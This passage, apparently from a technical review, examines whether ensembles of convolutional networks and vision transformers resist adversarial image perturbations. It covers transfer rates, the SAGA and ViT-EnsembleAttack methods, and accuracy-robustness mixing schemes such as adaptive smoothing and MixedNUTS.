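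Kousar and Zia tested the 12 blocks one at a time, and only one did significantly more damage than its shuffled version. On DeiT-Small, the real and shuffled versions differed by up to 8.7 points in a single layer, so the control can detect differences when they exist.

As a control, an evaluator could record how far an adversarial image shifts each block's output, then add a shuffled copy of that shift to the same block's output while the network processes the clean image. If the shuffled shift changes the prediction as often as the real one, the block's position explains the failure better than its type does. To separate the effects of type and position, the evaluator could attack the versions of MambaVision that Hatamizadeh and Kautz trained with the blocks in other orders.

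## Combining separate convolutional and transformer models

The case for using a cross-architecture ensemble of a convolutional network and a transformer as a defence has three premises:

1. A perturbation made on one family seldom fools the other.
2. An attacker therefore has to fool both models with one perturbation.
3. Within the same budget, fooling both is much harder than fooling one.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) found in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples transfer poorly between convolutional and transformer models. They combined the two kinds of model in an ensemble, but an attacker with the weights of both could still defeat it.

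### Transfer between the members

The ensemble pairs ViT-L/16 with BiT, a large ResNet. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which a perturbation made on one network fooled another. Each figure is the highest success rate among three attacks (FGSM, PGD and momentum) with a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255, on 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly.

| Perturbation made on | ViT-L/16 | BiT-101x3 | ResNet-164 |
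|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 75.5 | 62.0 | 19.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.9 | 45.0 | 14.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 89.6 | 44.7 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 front end (hybrid) | 51.5 | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| BiT-101x3 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-56 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 87.2 |

Perturbations transfer from BiT to ViT-L/16 only 13.7% of the time, but from ViT-L/16 to BiT 44.7% of the time. Transfer between BiT and the ordinary ResNets is less frequent than from ViT-L/16 to BiT, although BiT and the ResNets are all convolutional. The difference between convolution and attention therefore can't fully explain the transfer rates. Pre-training may matter as much, since Mahmood and colleagues pre-trained the transformers and BiT on ImageNet-21K but not the ResNets.

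Perturbations may also transfer poorly because the attack is weak. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested this by attacking the class token after every block of a ViT, as if each block were a separate classifier. The resulting perturbations transferred well to other types of model.

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses four surrogates: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, a distilled DeiT-B and the hybrid Visformer-S. It makes three randomised variants of each surrogate. One drops some attention heads, one rescales the attention scores, and one mixes features in the fully connected layers. A search sets the amount of randomness by testing each variant's perturbations on the other three surrogates. The attack then gives more weight to surrogates with a low loss, because it has not yet fooled them, and takes steps three times the usual size.

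With a perturbation limit of 16/255 and random resizing of the image, the attack fooled four undefended convolutional networks on 97.0% to 99.2% of images, compared with 60.9% to 67.3% for averaging the same four surrogates. On MobileViTv2, a hybrid, the attack succeeded on 97.2% of images and averaging on 58.3%. Cao and colleagues used images that the targets already classified almost perfectly, so ordinary errors should not inflate these rates. The results for the adversarially trained ViT, however, suggest a fault in the set-up, because every attack, even the weakest, scored between 97.4% and 98.0% on it.

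Across all settings, the attack averaged 88.3% on the convolutional group, 15.3 points above SMER, the best earlier method. Part of that lead comes from using a larger step size than the rival methods, since tripling the step raised plain averaging from 48.1% to 65.5%. With the smaller step, the attack still reached 81.0%.

Cao and colleagues attacked one target at a time, but the same perturbations fooled the transformer CaiT-S/24 on 99.9% of images and a ResNet-152 on 97.0%, so at least 96.9% of images fooled both. An ensemble that returned one of the two models' answers would fail on all of those images.

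### One perturbation for both models

Whether an attacker has to fool both models depends on how the system combines them. Mahmood and colleagues' ensemble picks one of its two models at random for each image, so its robust accuracy is the average of the two models' robust accuracies. An attacker who always fools one model and never the other succeeds half the time, or more often if the system allows repeated attempts.

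An attacker with both sets of weights can do better by using both gradients. Take four pixel values and two linear scores for the true class:

s₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄
s₂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The gradients are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which are orthogonal. FGSM on the first model subtracts ε from every value. This lowers s₁ by 4ε and leaves s₂ unchanged, so the attack does not transfer. But subtracting ε from only x₁ and x₂ lowers both scores by 2ε. If the system averages the scores, the result is x₁ + x₂, and FGSM on that average produces this perturbation.

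More generally, suppose all gradient entries have the same magnitude and the two models' gradients agree in sign on a share p of them. An attacker who changes only the input values where the signs agree gets p of the full effect on each model. With 55% agreement, that is 55% on both models, whereas a perturbation transferred from one model has 10% of the full effect on the other. Low transfer is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble resists an attacker who has both gradients.

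In the four-pixel example, the joint attack at 4/255 does as much damage to each model as a separate attack at 2/255, which is still enough to defeat an undefended network.

### The Self-Attention Gradient Attack

Mahmood and colleagues turned this idea into the Self-Attention Gradient Attack, or SAGA. At each step, it moves the image by the sign of a blended gradient:

G = a_c·∇L_c + a_v·φ ⊙ ∇L_v

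L_c and L_v are the losses of the convolutional network and the transformer, and a_c and a_v are weights that the attacker chooses. The map φ combines the transformer's attention weights across all its layers and multiplies the result by the image, which emphasises the pixels that influence the transformer most.

The weights matter a great deal. The table shows each model's accuracy under attack, with perturbations limited to 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.062 (about 16/255) on ImageNet.

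| Ensemble | Dataset | Weight on ViT, weight on convolutional network | ViT-L/16 | Convolutional network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT and BiT | CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 94.9% | 0.1% | 47.5% |
| ViT and BiT | CIFAR-10 | 0.9998, 0.0002 | 27.3% | 24.7% | 26.0% |
| ViT and ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 7.3% | 38.3% | 22.8% |
| ViT and ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 0.01, 0.99 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 15.0% |
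| ViT and BiT | CIFAR-100 | 0.9985, 0.0015 | 16.7% | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| ViT and BiT | ImageNet | 0.99, 0.01 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 12.7% |

With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the attack is very effective against BiT but barely affects the transformer, probably because BiT's gradient is far larger and so determines the sign of the summed gradient at nearly every pixel. An evaluator who tested only equal weights would report 47.5% robust accuracy for a system whose true robust accuracy is at most 26.0%.

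The 26.0% is only an upper bound. Auto-PGD reduced each model alone to 0.0%, whereas SAGA uses a fixed step size and hand-set weights. The study's text gives a 91.8% success rate on ImageNet, but its detailed results imply 87.3%.

Low transfer between two models does not guarantee that their ensemble is robust. Perturbations transferred between ViT-L/16 and ResNet-164 on only 14.8% and 5.0% of images, compared with 44.7% and 13.7% for ViT-L/16 and BiT. Yet the ResNet pair was less accurate under SAGA, at 15.0% versus 26.0% for the BiT pair.

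Another way of combining two models did no better. The Trash is Treasure defence runs an attack on one model and passes the altered image to a second model trained on such images. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) built one version from BiT and a ViT, because attacks transfer poorly between them, and another from two convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet. They attacked both using momentum and gradients averaged over the defence's randomness. On CIFAR-10, the mixed pair kept 8.6% accuracy under attack and the convolutional pair 26.2%, although the mixed pair was more accurate on clean images.

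### Attackers without the weights

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that the ensemble still protects against black-box attackers. They tested it against RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label and adjusts its perturbation after each query, with 10,000 queries per image. The ensemble's robust accuracy exceeded a single model's by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet.

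Some of that gain may come from randomness rather than architecture. The system picks a model at random for every query, so the same image can get different answers, which would mislead any search that relies on them. An attacker could repeat each query and compare the answers. Testing two transformers with the same random selection would show how much of the gain comes from randomness alone.

The second black-box attack trained a surrogate, ViT-B/32, on the whole CIFAR-10 training set with labels from the ensemble. Perturbations from this surrogate left the ensemble with 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model kept. But in a stronger attack from the transfer study, momentum perturbations from an ordinary ViT-B/32 left ViT-L/16 with 24.5% accuracy and BiT with 38.0%, so a random choice between them would be right about 31% of the time. This attack requires the training data and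 a similar pre-trained model, but no queries.

The ensemble was thus harder to attack without its weights, but the advantage was smaller than in the headline results. Newer attacks such as NAMEA narrow it further. In tests by Zou and colleagues, NAMEA beat the earlier ensemble attacks AdaEA by an average of 15.0 points and SMER by an average of 9.6.

### Pairing an accurate model with a robust one

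Other ensembles don't rely on low transfer. They pair an undefended model, which is accurate on clean images, with an adversarially trained one. In Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, the combined probability of class i is

(1 − α)·gᵢ(x) + α·hᵢ(x)

where g is the accurate model, h is the robust one and α is between ½ and 1. In the worst case, an attacker makes g give probability 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the true one. That moves the gap between the two classes by 1 − α in the attacker's favour. If h still favours the true class by a margin m, it moves the gap back by α·m. The combined prediction is therefore safe whenever

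m ≥ (1 − α)/α

With α = 0.8, the robust model has to lead by 0.25. The guarantee holds because a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far the undefended model can shift the average. Logits are unbounded, so averaging them would not give this guarantee.

Adaptive smoothing adds a small mixing network that sets α for each image based on signs of an attack. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps α fixed and transforms the robust model's logits. Bai, Zhou and colleagues observed that robust models are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The transformation widens this difference using a function with three adjustable parameters, and needs no further training. On CIFAR-10, α is 0.999, so the accurate model can overrule the robust one only when the gap between the robust model's top two transformed probabilities is below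 about 0.001.

The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger adaptive version, at 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| System | Accurate model | Robust model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152: 98.50%, 0.00% | RaWideResNet-70-16: 93.27%, 71.07% | 95.19%, 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152: 98.50%, 0.00% | WideResNet-70-16: 93.25%, 70.69% | 95.23%, 68.06% |
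| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-152: 91.38%, 0.00% | WideResNet-70-16: 75.22%, 42.67% | 83.08%, 41.80% |
| MixedNUTS, ImageNet | ConvNeXt V2-L: 86.18%, 0.00% | Swin-L: 78.92%, 59.56% | 81.48%, 58.50% |

All the robustness comes from the adversarially trained model, and each combination is slightly less robust than that model alone. On CIFAR-10, both models are convolutional, so differences between architecture families can't affect the result. The ImageNet pair combines a convolutional network with a transformer, but the method would work the same way with two networks of the same type.

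The ensembles have higher clean accuracy than their own robust members, but a single network has since overtaken both on CIFAR-10. The ViT-L/2 that Wu and colleagues trained has higher clean and robust accuracy, with about 60% as many parameters as MixedNUTS. MixedNUTS could use that network as its robust member.

The cap on the weaker model's influence is essential. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using several vision encoders, and found that the least robust encoder limited the whole model's robustness. This is probably because such models don't limit how much one encoder's features can change the answer.

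### Attacking the combined output

An evaluator has to attack the system's final output, using gradients through every member and through the rule that combines them. Bai, Anderson and colleagues found that a perturbation aimed only at their robust model had little effect on the accurate, undefended one, so testing the ensemble with such perturbations would overstate its robustness. Their own tests also gave the attacker the mixing network's gradient, and one version of AutoAttack included a loss that pushes α down, which gives the undefended model more weight.

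The combining rule can also mask gradients. MixedNUTS reduces the accurate model's output to a choice of class, which has no useful gradient, and its reshaping function is nearly flat for small logits. Bai, Zhou and colleagues therefore computed gradients on a smooth substitute that mostly bypasses the reshaping, then tested the resulting images on the real system. On CIFAR-100, this lowered robust accuracy to 41.80%, compared with 42.97% when the gradient had to pass through the reshaping. In the latter case, Square Attack also found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 70.08% on CIFAR-10 under its standard AutoAttack and at 69.71% under the adaptive attack.

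An attack on a system that chooses among models at random should maximise the average loss over all possible choices. Rathbun and colleagues model attack and defence as a game in which the defender chooses the probability of using each defence and the attacker chooses among attacks. They use linear programming to find the best strategy for each side, and report a 37.3% increase in robustness on CIFAR-10 over any single defence they tested. A stronger attack that the game did not include could lower that figure.
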